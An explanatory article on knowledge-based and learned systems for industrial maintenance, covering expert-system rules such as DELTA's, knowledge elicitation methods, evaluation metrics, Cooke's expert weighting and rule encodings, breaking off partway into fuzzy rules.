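# Expert knowledge and machine learning in industrial AI: building, combining and comparing systems for reliability and maintenance

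## Knowledge-based systems and learned models in a plant

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used in factories, power plants and similar installations. One of its oldest uses is maintenance, which involves noticing that a machine is going wrong, finding out why, and deciding when to repair it. Engineers can automate this work in two ways. They can build a knowledge-based system, in which software reasons from facts and rules that record what experienced people know. In the 1970s and 1980s most people called this an expert system. Or they can train a learned model on records from the plant, so that its behaviour comes from the data instead of hand-written rules. A hybrid system combines explicit expert knowledge with a learned model.

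### Faults, failures and scarce records

Maintenance engineers distinguish between a failure and a fault. A failure is the event in which an item loses the ability to do what its users require, and a fault is the lasting state of being unable to do it. Electropedia's *failure* (2020), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes this distinction. Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. Once it takes longer than that, it has failed, and from then on it has a fault. Because a safety valve sits idle most of the time, the failure may be discovered only at the next test. The maintenance log then records the date of discovery rather than the date of failure, which causes problems when someone later trains a model on that log.

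Under the strict definitions, a fault normally comes after a failure. People who work on fault detection use the word more loosely, for a defect that is growing while the machine still does its job. Rausand lists this early stage as an "incipient failure", a category from the reliability data project OREDA for an imperfection that engineers expect to lead to a more serious failure if nobody corrects it.

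A failure mode is the way an item fails to do its job. If a pump must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, its failure modes include no output, too little, too much, and output that fluctuates too widely. Rausand points out that corrosion is a mechanism that may cause one of these modes, not a mode itself, although some data sources list it as one.

Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, or FMECA, organizes this vocabulary into a table. Engineers go through a machine's components and give each failure mode a row, with its likely causes, its effects on the machine and the plant, and a criticality rating that combines how severe the effects are with how often they expect them. For the pump, the row "too little output" might give a worn impeller as the cause and an overheating reactor downstream as the effect. A finished FMECA already records expert knowledge, so it is an obvious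 starting point for a knowledge-based system. It is awkward to use for diagnosis, though, because it goes from the failure to its effects, while a mechanic sees the effects and needs to find the cause.

Plants monitor their machines to see the effects early. ISO (2004), in a vocabulary that a 2012 edition replaced, defines condition monitoring as the "detection and collection of information and data that indicate the state of a machine". These data include vibration, temperature and pressure readings. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, a survey of five years of research, describe condition-based maintenance as acting when a reading crosses a threshold. Predictive maintenance forecasts the machine's future health so that the plant can pick the best time for the repair. The forecast is often a remaining useful life, the estimated time the machine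 will run before it needs repair or replacement.

Forecasts of this kind need examples of machines wearing out, but a well-run plant produces few because crews usually repair equipment before it breaks down completely. Hamilton and Ali call the lack of authentic run-to-failure data the greatest single threat to data-driven methods. Researchers use public data sets instead, such as NASA's turbofan engine set and the FEMTO bearing set. The NASA engines are simulated, and the FEMTO bearings wore out within hours on a test rig, so neither set closely resembles the history of a working plant.

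### Inside a knowledge-based system

In July 1983 General Electric's research laboratory delivered a troubleshooting computer system, DELTA, to the company's locomotive business. It was for "running repair shops", where mechanics receive a partly disabled diesel-electric locomotive and a list of symptoms from its crew. Inexperienced mechanics could lose a lot of shop time on measurements and tests. Bonissone and Johnson (1983), in *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, described the prototype and printed some of its rules, so readers can follow how the program works.

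Its knowledge base held about 530 rules. Roughly 330 dealt with diagnosis and repair, and the other 200 ran a help system that showed drawings and video of the parts. The program also kept a list of current facts about the locomotive in the shop: its model year, the reported symptoms, its history of failures, and whatever the mechanic had measured so far. The inference engine applies the rules to these facts. It contains no knowledge of locomotives, so it can be reused with rules about something else. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes an earlier example of such reuse in PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Its builders at Stanford took MYCIN, an older medical program, removed its rules about infectious diseases, and used what remained as PUFF's inference engine.

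Three of DELTA's rules form a chain from a gauge reading to a diagnosis. In plain English, and slightly shortened, they are:

- Rule 1270: if the mechanic attaches a test gauge known to be good, and it gives the same reading as the locomotive's own fuel-pressure gauge, then the locomotive's gauge is accurate.
- Rule 760: if the engine is at idle, the fuel pressure is below 38 psi, the reading came from the locomotive's gauge, and that gauge is accurate, then the fuel system has a fault.
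- Rule 1460: when the fuel system has a fault, tell the mechanic so, and check for a faulty fuel-system component.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Suppose the locomotive's engine is idling, the locomotive's gauge shows 31 psi, and a good test gauge also shows 31. The inference engine scans the rules for one whose conditions all hold. Rule 1270 qualifies, so the inference engine adds "the gauge is accurate" to the list of facts. This fact completes the conditions of rule 760, which adds "the fuel system has a fault", and that triggers rule 1460. The process stops when no further rule applies.

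Backward chaining starts from a suspected answer and looks for support. The engine takes "the fuel system has a fault" as its goal and finds that rule 760 could establish it. Each of the rule's four conditions then becomes a smaller goal. The program can look up the first three or ask about them. For the fourth, the accuracy of the gauge, the engine finds rule 1270 and prompts the mechanic to attach the test gauge. If the two readings agree, the fourth condition holds and so does the diagnosis. Working backwards spares the mechanic any tests that don't bear on the current suspicion.

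DELTA combined forward and backward chaining. Its backward interpreter worked through hypotheses drawn from the initial symptoms, and each new fact triggered the forward interpreter, which derived what else followed. Rule 1460 was one of the rules that only the forward interpreter could use. Once rule 760 had established a fuel fault, rule 1460 fired automatically and started a new backward search through the fuel system's components. The forward interpreter could not request information from the mechanic, so in the real program the gauge test in rule 1270 came up during backward chaining.

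Much of the expertise in this chain is in rule 1270. Someone with a manual could probably have written the 38 psi limit, but suspecting the gauge before blaming the fuel system takes experience. Without that check, the program would diagnose a fuel fault in any locomotive whose gauge read low.

Explicit rules also make explanation fairly easy. An explanation facility records which rules fired and on which facts, and displays that record on request. If a user asked why such a program had diagnosed a fuel fault, it could list the four conditions of rule 760 and show that the fourth depended on the test-gauge comparison. Users could answer DELTA's questions with "Why?" as well as yes, no or unknown.

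Bonissone and Johnson gave no count of DELTA's correct and incorrect diagnoses. They reported "promising results" within months of delivery, with six months of field testing still ahead. Their account is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its diagnoses were, though it is good evidence that such a program could run on the small computers of 1983.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

DELTA's 530 rules came from a senior field service engineer and represented that engineer's knowledge only "partially"; General Electric planned to expand the set to about 1,200. Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, names Aldo Cimino, who was retiring from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years, as one of the experts behind a system that Campbell developed in 1985, reportedly to take his place. Accounts conflict on what the program did. Oravec describes it as gauging how long to cook the products. A wall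 text from the period, Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, describes a "Cooker Advisor" for diagnosing malfunctions in the cookers that sterilise canned food, and prints one of its rules: if the temperature at a certain cooling spray is off, the air signals to and from its controller are correct, and the control valve is not open, then the valve is not working properly. The diagnostic account is more credible because it includes one of the program's rules.

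Programs like these came from a change in AI researchers' thinking. In the 1960s, many had looked for general methods of reasoning that would work on any problem. Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group began building a chemistry program called DENDRAL in 1965, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. If so, the hard part of building a program is getting knowledge from experts rather than designing the inference engine. That work became the job of a new specialist, the knowledge engineer, who works with the expert to extract the rules and put them in a form the program can use.

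Experts are poor at stating what they know. Feigenbaum wrote that much of their knowledge is private, more because they are unable to share it than because they are reluctant to, since the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Such tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses reliably but cannot readily put into words. PUFF's 55 rules, which no medical textbook recorded at the time, came from 100 carefully chosen patient cases. The knowledge engineers drafted rules, tested them on further cases and took the wrong diagnoses back to the physician, who was sometimes surprised or frustrated by the gaps.

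Feigenbaum called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and the name is still used. A team can reuse an inference engine, but every rule takes time from an expert who has little to spare. PUFF, though, required less than 50 hours with its expert, and on 150 new cases its diagnoses agreed with human ones between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the researchers defined a match. But PUFF interpreted only one family of tests on one organ, whereas a locomotive has mechanical, electrical and fuel systems that disturb each other, and a plant may have hundreds of different machines. Nearly half a century after Feigenbaum's paper, Hamilton and Ali still list knowledge acquisition as a difficult and biased process.

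### The same diagnosis from data

A learned model gets round the interview by working from past cases. Suppose the locomotive shop has a few thousand old visits on file. Each record gives the fuel pressure at idle, the gap between the locomotive's gauge and a test gauge, and a label: the mechanic's eventual verdict on whether the fuel system had a fault. One of the simplest learned models, logistic regression, turns the two measurements into a probability *p* of a fault:

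*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁ × pressure + *w*₂ × gap

Training sets the values of *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The training program starts with arbitrary values and computes *p* for every old visit. It then compares *p* with the visit's label and assigns a penalty of −ln *p* if there was a fault and −ln(1 − *p*) if there was none. A wrong prediction therefore gets a much larger penalty when *p* is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. The program shifts the three values slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

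Suppose training ends with *b* = 19 and both weights at −0.5, with pressure and gap in psi. A reading of 31 psi with no gap between the gauges gives a fault probability of 0.97. At 38 psi with no gap, the probability is 0.5, which matches the expert's limit even though nobody entered that limit into the model. If the gauge shows 31 psi but differs from the test gauge by 10 psi, the probability drops to 0.18. The weight on the gap helps the model distinguish a bad gauge from a bad fuel system, but only because somebody recorded the test gauge's reading at each visit. A neural network trains by the same basic procedure with far more weights, and it can take in a raw vibration signal, whereas logistic regression needs a few well-chosen measurements.

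The two approaches therefore have different requirements. A knowledge-based system needs an expert's time and, when in use, answers to questions, including some that no sensor can provide. It does not need a history of breakdowns, because an engineer who understands a new pump can write a rule for a failure that has never happened. A learned model needs that history, with trustworthy labels and enough faults among the healthy cases. It also needs future operating conditions to resemble those in the records, and Hamilton and Ali list poor performance in new environments among the main weaknesses of data-driven methods. They also report that these methods are generally more accurate than purely knowledge-based ones, though the significance of that result depends on what accuracy measures.

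### Counting right and wrong alarms

Any system that raises alarms can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive (TP) is an alarm for a real fault, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm, a warning that no real fault follows or explains. A false negative (FN) is a fault that the system missed. A true negative (TN) is a healthy case that it left alone. The usual measures combine these four counts:

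- Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system got right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision, the share of alarms that were right: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of faults that the system caught: TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Take 1,000 cases, 10 of them with faults. One system never raises an alarm. Another raises 28, of which 8 are right.

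| | No alarms | 28 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (TP) | 0 | 8 |
| Faults missed (FN) | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 20 |
| Healthy cases left alone (TN) | 990 | 970 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Precision | undefined | 28.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.42 |

The silent system is 99% accurate but useless, since it detects no faults. Its accuracy is even higher than that of the system that catches eight faults out of ten, because the 990 healthy cases dominate the calculation. Faults are rare in any well-maintained plant, so accuracy alone is almost no guide to how well a system detects them.

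The F1 score avoids that problem but has others. It gives precision and recall equal weight, which few plants would do. A missed crack in a turbine blade can cost far more than an unnecessary inspection, while on a cheap fan the inspection may cost more than the missed fault. With only 10 faults in the test, catching one more or one fewer changes recall by ten percentage points, so small differences between systems may be due to chance. The score also ignores the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead of a failure the warning comes. An alarm ten minutes before a bearing seizes counts the same as one three weeks before, though only the earlier one leaves time to order the part. The labels can also be uncertain. If a crew replaces a bearing because of an alarm and scraps the old one without inspecting it, nobody can tell whether the alarm was a true positive.

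## Getting knowledge out of experts

Like DELTA's builders, most plants depend on a few experienced people whose knowledge nobody has written down. Getting this knowledge from them is called knowledge elicitation. The usual order is to choose the experts, read the plant's existing documents, interview the experts, watch them work, review the resulting rules with them, and settle their disagreements. There is no general theory of how to do this. Shadbolt calls it "an art as much as a science" in *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to the techniques.

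### Before the first interview

The choice of expert affects which techniques will work. Shadbolt describes three rough types. An academic has a well-organized theory of the subject and likes explaining it, but may be remote from everyday problems. A practitioner solves those problems daily, mostly by rules of thumb, and may have a weaker grasp of the theory. A "samurai" is a pure performer whose responses have become automatic. In a plant these might be the pump manufacturer's designer, the maintenance engineer on shift, and the fitter who can align a shaft by feel. The designer will do well in an interview, but the fitter will probably demonstrate alignment rather than explain it, so the knowledge engineer should watch the fitter work.

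Reading comes next, because expert time is scarce and a knowledge engineer who doesn't know the machine will miss much of what the expert does. FMECA tables are the best place to start. To work back from an effect to its possible causes, the knowledge engineer can collect every row that lists that effect. For low pump output, the causes might include a worn impeller, a blocked strainer, a half-closed valve and air in the suction line. The expert then has to explain how to tell these causes apart and which to check first, since FMECA tables rarely cover that.

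*First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of knowledge acquisition methods, warns that builders tend to overvalue both textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems. Asking experts how they work is therefore not enough.

### Five techniques

Almost everyone begins with an interview, and the most productive kind to start with is a structured one. In Shadbolt's version, the expert spends about ten minutes outlining the task's possible outcomes, the variables that affect them, and the main rules that connect the variables to the outcomes. The interviewer then works through each rule with a fixed set of prompts. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns a remark into a rule. Asking "Is that always the case?" finds the rule's limits, and asking what would happen if some condition did not hold produces a rule for the opposite situation. When an interviewer asked a geologist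 why grain size mattered, the geologist said that coarse crystals form when rock cools slowly, deep underground. This answer gave the rule "if the grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic", meaning that it formed at depth.

Structured interviews cover many topics with few resources, and the fixed prompts make the transcripts fairly easy to analyse. However, they miss tacit knowledge. Once a skill has become automatic, the expert may reply that the decision was obviously right, or may give a sound decision and then invent a reason for it. The interviewer can't easily tell an invented reason from a real one.

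A think-aloud protocol gets closer to the real reasoning than an interview does. The expert describes each step while working on an actual problem, and the knowledge engineer records it. The transcript, called the "protocol", shows the order in which experts do things, when they use a particular piece of knowledge, and whether they do what they claimed in the interview. Talking while working is tiring, and a few minutes of speech can take a long time to analyse. There is rarely time for more than a handful of cases, so they need to be representative. Talking can also make the expert perform worse, much as drivers get worse when they attend consciously to gear, speed and engine revs. To avoid this, Shadbolt suggests having a second expert supply the commentary, or having the first comment afterwards on a video. The technique is worth the effort when experts show the skill only while doing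 the task, as in tracing an intermittent electrical fault.

Knowledge engineers can't plan to observe rare and urgent events such as turbine trips. For these events, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method, in which the expert recounts one real incident and the interviewer goes back through it three times. The first pass builds a timeline and marks each decision. On the second, the interviewer asks what the expert was seeing, hearing or smelling at each point, and what information they used. On the third, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as how a novice might have acted differently. A session takes about two hours. It yields the cues behind a decision and the options the expert rejected, neither of which is likely to be in the incident report. However, the method relies on memory, and Shadbolt found that people in busy jobs sometimes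 merge several incidents into one and get confused when asked for a timeline. It also works badly when a team handled the event, because no one person saw all of it.

Card sorting shows how an expert divides up a subject. The knowledge engineer writes the name of one item on each card, and the expert sorts the cards into piles, names the piles, then shuffles and sorts again by a different criterion. Shadbolt's geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks in seven ways, including by colour, density and grain size. This gives each rock a row of seven pile numbers, which the knowledge engineer can read as a rule, although the rules are long and full of redundant conditions. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite have identical rows, so the knowledge engineer would next ask how the geologist tells them apart. Sorting is quick, easy to analyse, and requires little prior knowledge from the person running it. It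 suits a plant where people use dozens of fault names and nobody has recorded how the faults differ, but it doesn't show what to do first.

The repertory grid, which grew out of the psychologist George Kelly's work in the 1950s, brings out finer distinctions than a card sort. The interviewer names three faults, say imbalance, misalignment and bearing wear, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert might answer that imbalance and misalignment tend to show up straight after reassembly, whereas wear builds up slowly. "Sudden or gradual" then becomes a scale, and the expert rates every fault on it from 1 to 5. Other sets of three faults produce more scales. The finished grid shows which faults the expert considers nearly the same, and so where the system will need an extra test to tell them apart. The rating is tedious, since 20 faults on 15 scales require 300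 judgements. It is worth the effort when similar faults need different repairs; otherwise a card sort is enough.

Whichever technique they use, knowledge engineers should then explain the resulting rules to the expert, who corrects them. Shadbolt calls this "teachback". It works best with cases, as when PUFF's builders took the program's wrong diagnoses back to their physician. Developers have begun to let language models run some of these interviews, but the expert still has to check the rules.

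### Which technique gets the most

Few people have compared the techniques experimentally. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested structured interviews, think-aloud protocols, card sorts and laddered grids with eight experts in each of two subjects. In a laddered grid, the interviewer and the expert draw a hierarchy together, moving down by asking for examples and up by asking what several items have in common. Think-aloud protocols were the least efficient of the four techniques, despite their popularity.

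That result should count against using them as the default, but it may not fully apply to maintenance. In both subjects the expert's task was to classify things, and sorting cards is already close to that task. Fault-finding on a running machine depends more on the order of the checks, which is where a think-aloud protocol is most useful.

Experts are poor judges of the techniques. They often feel they are performing badly when they sort cards, because the task is nothing like their normal work. But Shadbolt reports that the yield from card sorting is as good as that from interviews and observation, and sometimes better. A knowledge engineer who drops card sorting because the expert found it silly may be giving up the better method.

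Burton and colleagues also ran the procedure on people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A set of rules can therefore look sensible without containing any expertise, so reading a rule base is not enough to justify approving it. Reviewers need to test it on cases with known answers, preferably ones that an intelligent outsider would get wrong.

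Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, brought together methods from several fields, including expert systems, decision research and human factors. Shadbolt cites their work for the idea that different techniques bring out different kinds of knowledge, but says only that this is alleged. *First generation expert systems* found that no method was best in every case, and advised choosing one to suit the subject, the task, the expert and the knowledge engineer. The safest course is to use at least two techniques, including one that involves watching the expert handle real cases.

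### Steps that experts leave out

The clearest measurements of what experts omit come from surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined films of three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers compared what each surgeon said with a full list of steps they had compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

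The same three surgeons then went through cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods, including the critical decision method, for uncovering the thinking behind skilled work. Before any prompting, they described 44% of the 46 steps on average. Prompting raised this to 66%, so even a careful interview with one expert left out about a third of the procedure. Three surgeons and one operation are a small sample, and the percentages can't be applied directly to mechanics. The omissions are still worrying for maintenance, because decisions were among the steps the surgeons most often left out, and a diagnostic rule base consists mostly of decisions.

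One remedy is to interview several experts and merge their accounts. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, did this for the same operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, sent each one a written version to correct, combined the six versions, and sent the combined version back to the surgeons. They then randomly assigned 26 trainees to lessons based on the merged account or to the usual lessons. Surgeons who didn't know which lessons each trainee had received scored the trainees' performance on a model, using a 19-point checklist. Trainees given the new lessons averaged 17.75, and those given the usual lessons averaged 15.14.

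Some of that gap may come from the design of the test, because the checklist and the aid that the higher-scoring group had used in practice both came from the merged account. The study is good evidence that the merged account contained teachable steps that ordinary lessons missed, but weaker evidence of how much better trainees who used the aid would do with a patient.

### Thresholds that nobody can state

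Maintenance experts often know which way a fault will move a machine's measurements, for example that pressure will fall while vibration rises, but not how far or how fast. These figures also vary with the machine's type, age and pattern of use. Young, West and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing Symbolic Expert Knowledge for the Development of Industrial Fault Detection Systems*, designed an elicitation method for this problem and applied it to boiler feed pumps at a British nuclear power station. The pumps supply water to the boilers of an advanced gas-cooled reactor, and faults in them can reduce the station's output or shut it down.

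The method describes all signal behaviour with four symbols: stable, rising, falling and fluctuating. In a first structured interview, the experts fill in a table for each fault, listing the relevant data streams, the symbol each one should show, and any comments, such as the physical reason for a trend. The knowledge engineer merges these tables into one, with a row for each fault and a column for each data stream. A prototype can then run with placeholder numbers.

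In the second interview, the experts supply the actual numbers. For a rise or a fall, they give the period over which it happens, the smallest change that counts, and how much both may vary. For a stable signal, they give upper and lower limits, and for a fluctuating one, the limits at which it stops counting as stable. Because the experts fill in blanks, nobody has to extract figures from hours of recorded conversation.

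Software then converts the signals into symbols. It cuts each signal into time segments and compares the average of a segment's first tenth with that of its last tenth. Suppose a pump's outlet pressure averages 160 bar at the start of a segment and 150 bar at the end, and the experts set the minimum change at a factor of 1.05. Since 160 is more than 1.05 × 150 = 157.5, the segment gets the symbol "falling". (Young and colleagues print the conditions for rising and falling the wrong way round.) A segment is stable if less than half of its readings lie outside the limits, and fluctuating if more than half do. Once every stream has a symbol, the inference engine searches the fault table for a matching row.

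The finished rule base covered 37 faults and 10 data streams, including pressure, temperature, flow, speed and vibration. The station's engineers had supplied the trends for each fault at the start of the project, so the interviews mostly filled in missing detail. Young and colleagues kept the rules in a spreadsheet that engineers could read and edit, and the program analysed each time segment in less than half a second. The pump study shows that engineers and programmers could agree on a compact way to write the rules down. Young and colleagues describe the system as accurate, but they do not report how many pump faults it caught or missed, so how well the rules work is an open question. They also do not report how many hours of expert time the system took.

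### Finding the rules by clustering

Young and colleagues also tried to avoid most of the interviewing. Their automated method converts historical data into the same symbols and records four values for each stream in each time segment: the direction of the trend, its size, whether the signal fluctuates, and a number describing the fluctuation. With dozens of streams, each segment becomes a list of about 200 numbers, far too many to plot.

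Principal component analysis reduces that list by finding the directions in which the data vary most and describing each segment by its position along them. The first two directions are enough to draw a two-dimensional map on which similar segments sit close together. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups the points in dense patches into clusters and leaves out isolated points. A person chooses which clusters to turn into rules. For each one chosen, the program writes a rule using only the streams whose symbols agree across the cluster.

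They tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993, with 52 data streams and 20 kinds of fault. They used a fifth of the data to find rules and the rest to test them. The map showed one large patch and two small ones, and the small ones matched two of the 20 faults. For comparison, they also wrote rules for the same two faults by hand, after inspecting ten examples of each data stream.

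| | Rules written by hand | Rules from clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce two rules | about 8 hours | under 30 seconds |
| Fault 2 caught | 379 of 380 (99.74%) | 353 of 380 (92.89%) |
| Fault 6 caught | 380 of 380 (100%) | 350 of 380 (92.11%) |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

The clustering route was about 960 times faster (the paper has "960%"). Young and colleagues call the percentages accuracy, but the figures are recall. They accept that 57 missed faults would be a problem in a nuclear plant, where they would prefer some false alarms to any misses.

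The two sets of rules are nearly the same, but their differences may explain the misses. Where both contain the same condition, the automated threshold is either the same as the handwritten one or stricter. The automated rule for Fault 2 also has 15 conditions, while the handwritten one has 12. A rule with more and stricter conditions will fire less often. If that is the cause, an engineer could probably catch some of the missed faults by relaxing a few thresholds.

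The test has two limits as evidence about elicitation. No expert took part in the manual route, so the eight hours measure time spent inspecting data, and interviews could take more or less. More importantly, the researchers relabelled the other 18 faults as normal operation. Zero false alarms therefore means that the rules raised no alarm during those faults, which in a real plant would be 18 kinds of missed fault. Clustering found the two faults that stood out most clearly on the map. It can quickly give an expert a first draft, but the expert must still decide whether a patch is a fault or a regular part of normal operation.

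### Rules from operators' adjustments

Another way to reduce the demands on experts is to collect their knowledge during ordinary work. *Reliability-Based Aggregation of Heterogeneous Knowledge to Assist Operators in Manufacturing*, by Nordsieck, Heider and colleagues, studies operators of 3D printers that build objects from layers of melted plastic. An operator prints a part, inspects it for defects, changes some of the printer's 600 or more settings, and tries again. The printer's log records every change but not the reason for it.

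The researchers therefore added a short dialogue to the printer software. After choosing new settings, the operator ticks the defects that prompted the change and indicates how confident they are. Nordsieck argues in *Data-based knowledge extraction and neuro-symbolic learning of parametrisation processes in manufacturing* (2024) that this is a good time to ask, because operators often have less to do between adjusting a process and inspecting the product. Over about two years, the operators made roughly 1,200 prints, and nine operators gave reasons for 411 of the prints.

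These records are ambiguous. If an operator ticks two defects and changes three settings, there are six possible links between a defect and a setting, and some of them are coincidental. The program weights every link and drops those with low weights. In the version that Nordsieck and colleagues recommend, a clustering algorithm groups prints with similar settings and similar quality. A link gets a high weight if most of the prints behind it fall into such groups, since prints outside them are more likely to reflect a mistake or an experiment. The program then averages the operators' changes to produce rules such as raising the print bed temperature by 5.2 degrees if the part warps.

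To test the rules, three experts separately judged and corrected a list of candidates. The researchers kept the 41 rules that at least two experts supported and compared the program's output with this list at three levels of strictness. Filtering raised the F1 score from 0.51 to 0.66 when a rule only had to link the right defect to the right setting, from 0.38 to 0.49 when the direction of the change also had to be right, and from 0.25 to 0.33 when the size of the change had to be within 30% of the experts' figure. At the strictest level, the one an operator needs, only about 17 of the program's 62 rules were right.

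A small trial gave a slightly more hopeful result. Three less experienced people used the rules to set up a difficult print, while three more experienced people worked without them. The less experienced group needed 5.0 attempts on average and the more experienced group 5.33. The less experienced group also got better quality over the first four attempts. However, some rules were wrong, and one person using them needed seven attempts. With only three people in each group, the trial is too small to show that the rules help, but it justifies a larger one.

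Nordsieck later tested whether the operators' reasons were worth collecting. Without them, the scores for rules with exact amounts fell by about 34% on average across the filtering methods. Only the method that relies on measured improvements in quality did better without the reasons, and it was the best of those tested on the unannotated data. A plant with good automatic quality measurements might therefore gain less from asking operators for their reasons. Nordsieck advises having experts validate the rules before operators use them, and also uses such rules to guide neural networks.

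### When experts disagree

The three printing experts accepted 62 different rules between them. All three accepted 20 of these, two accepted another 21, and only one accepted each of the remaining 21. The experts do the same job with the same kind of machine, but Nordsieck and colleagues attribute their disagreement to experience with different printers, materials and objects.

Combining experts' rules by majority vote is quick and removes many personal quirks, but it also removes anything that only one person knows. In a power plant, that person may be the only one who was on shift when a rare failure happened, and the lost rule may be the most valuable in the set. Averaging their numbers has a different problem. If one expert's vibration limit is right for an old pump and another's is right for a new one, the average is wrong for both.

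When two experts give conflicting rules, it is better to look for the reason before taking a vote. The knowledge engineer can find a case in which the rules give different answers and ask each expert what they would need to know to change their mind. Often the answer is a condition that both had taken for granted, such as the age of the pump, and both rules can be kept once it is added. If the experts still disagree, the knowledge base should record both versions and who gave them, so that they can be tested against later cases. The engineer should hold the first round of interviews separately, because in a group the others may defer to the most senior person.

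### Overconfidence and Cooke's method

Experts are particularly unreliable when a rule needs a probability. In Shadbolt's example, a car's engine will not turn over and its lights will not come on. The battery is probably flat, but it is hard to say whether the probability is 0.79, 0.9 or 0.95. Even experienced physicians estimate probabilities badly in their own field. People tend to stay close to their first guess and give too little weight to how common a fault is in general.

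Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure and correct this. The analyst mixes the real questions with test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. In a plant, a test question might be how many hours a certain pump ran between its last two bearing replacements. For every question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, a middle value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that the truth should exceed only 5% of the time.

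These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions *p* = 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts the actual proportions *s* over *N* test questions and calculates the mismatch:

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

A range that contains no true answers adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The analyst finds it by looking up 2*NI* in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise look well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

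Suppose two engineers answer ten test questions, and engineer B gives much narrower ranges than engineer A.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each range | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch *I* | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside expert B's ranges, when only one should have. The analyst then asks both experts how likely a pump with a noisy bearing is to run for another 100 hours. A says 70% and B says 10%. A simple average gives 40%, while Cooke's weights give 69.7%. Many analysts also set a minimum calibration score, which would exclude B.

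The method measures how well people estimate quantities, so a low score is no reason to discard B's other rules. B may still be the better person to ask about which part to inspect first. The test questions also need reliable answers. If the answers come from a maintenance log that dates failures by when they were discovered, an expert who correctly remembers when a failure happened could lose marks.

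## Encoding the knowledge: rules, fuzzy logic, probabilities, cases and graphs

Once the experts have said what they know, the knowledge engineer has to put it into a form that software can apply. Every form loses some of the knowledge, and a pump with two possible faults shows how the forms differ. The pump's bearing can wear out, or its shaft can be out of line with the motor's. Both faults make the pump vibrate. A worn bearing usually runs hot as well, while misalignment seldom produces much heat. The limits and probabilities in this example are invented.

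### If-then rules

Two rules separate the faults:

- If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is above 80 °C, then the bearing is worn.
- If vibration is above 6 mm/s and the bearing is at 80 °C or below, then the shaft is misaligned.

An engineer can write these rules in a minute, and a mechanic can read them without training. Their weakness is that they use sharp limits. A pump that vibrates at 7 mm/s gets a shaft alignment at 80 °C and a new bearing at 81 °C, although a temperature sensor can easily be a degree out. At 5.9 mm/s the program raises no alarm. The expert who gave the figure of 80 probably meant "somewhere around 80". Young and colleagues, who built the fault table for boiler feed pumps, note that engineers' diagnostic rules are often subjective and therefore hard to implement. Programmers commonly require several high readings in a row before a rule applies. This stops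 the alarm from flickering, but a slow drift past 80 °C still changes the diagnosis.

The rules also assume one fault at a time. If the bearing is worn and the shaft is misaligned, the program reports only the bearing, and the pump still vibrates after the repair. An engineer could add a rule for both faults, but the number of possible rules grows quickly, because *n* symptoms at *k* levels each give *kⁿ* combinations. With four symbols for each of 10 data streams, the boiler feed pump table could have had 4¹⁰ rows, or about a million. It needed only 37, because most combinations never occur. Growth becomes a problem when the meaning of one symptom depends on several others, since each exception then needs its own rule. Ripple-down rules, which attach each correction to the rule that went wrong, are one way to organize these exceptions.

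### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one. A membership function assigns each reading a degree, from 0 to 1, to which it fits a word such as "high". For the pump, the functions could be straight slopes centred on the old limits:

- High vibration: 0 up to 4 mm/s, then (*v* − 4) / 4, reaching 1 at 8 mm/s
- Hot bearing: 0 up to 70 °C, then (*t* − 70) / 20, reaching 1 at 90 °C

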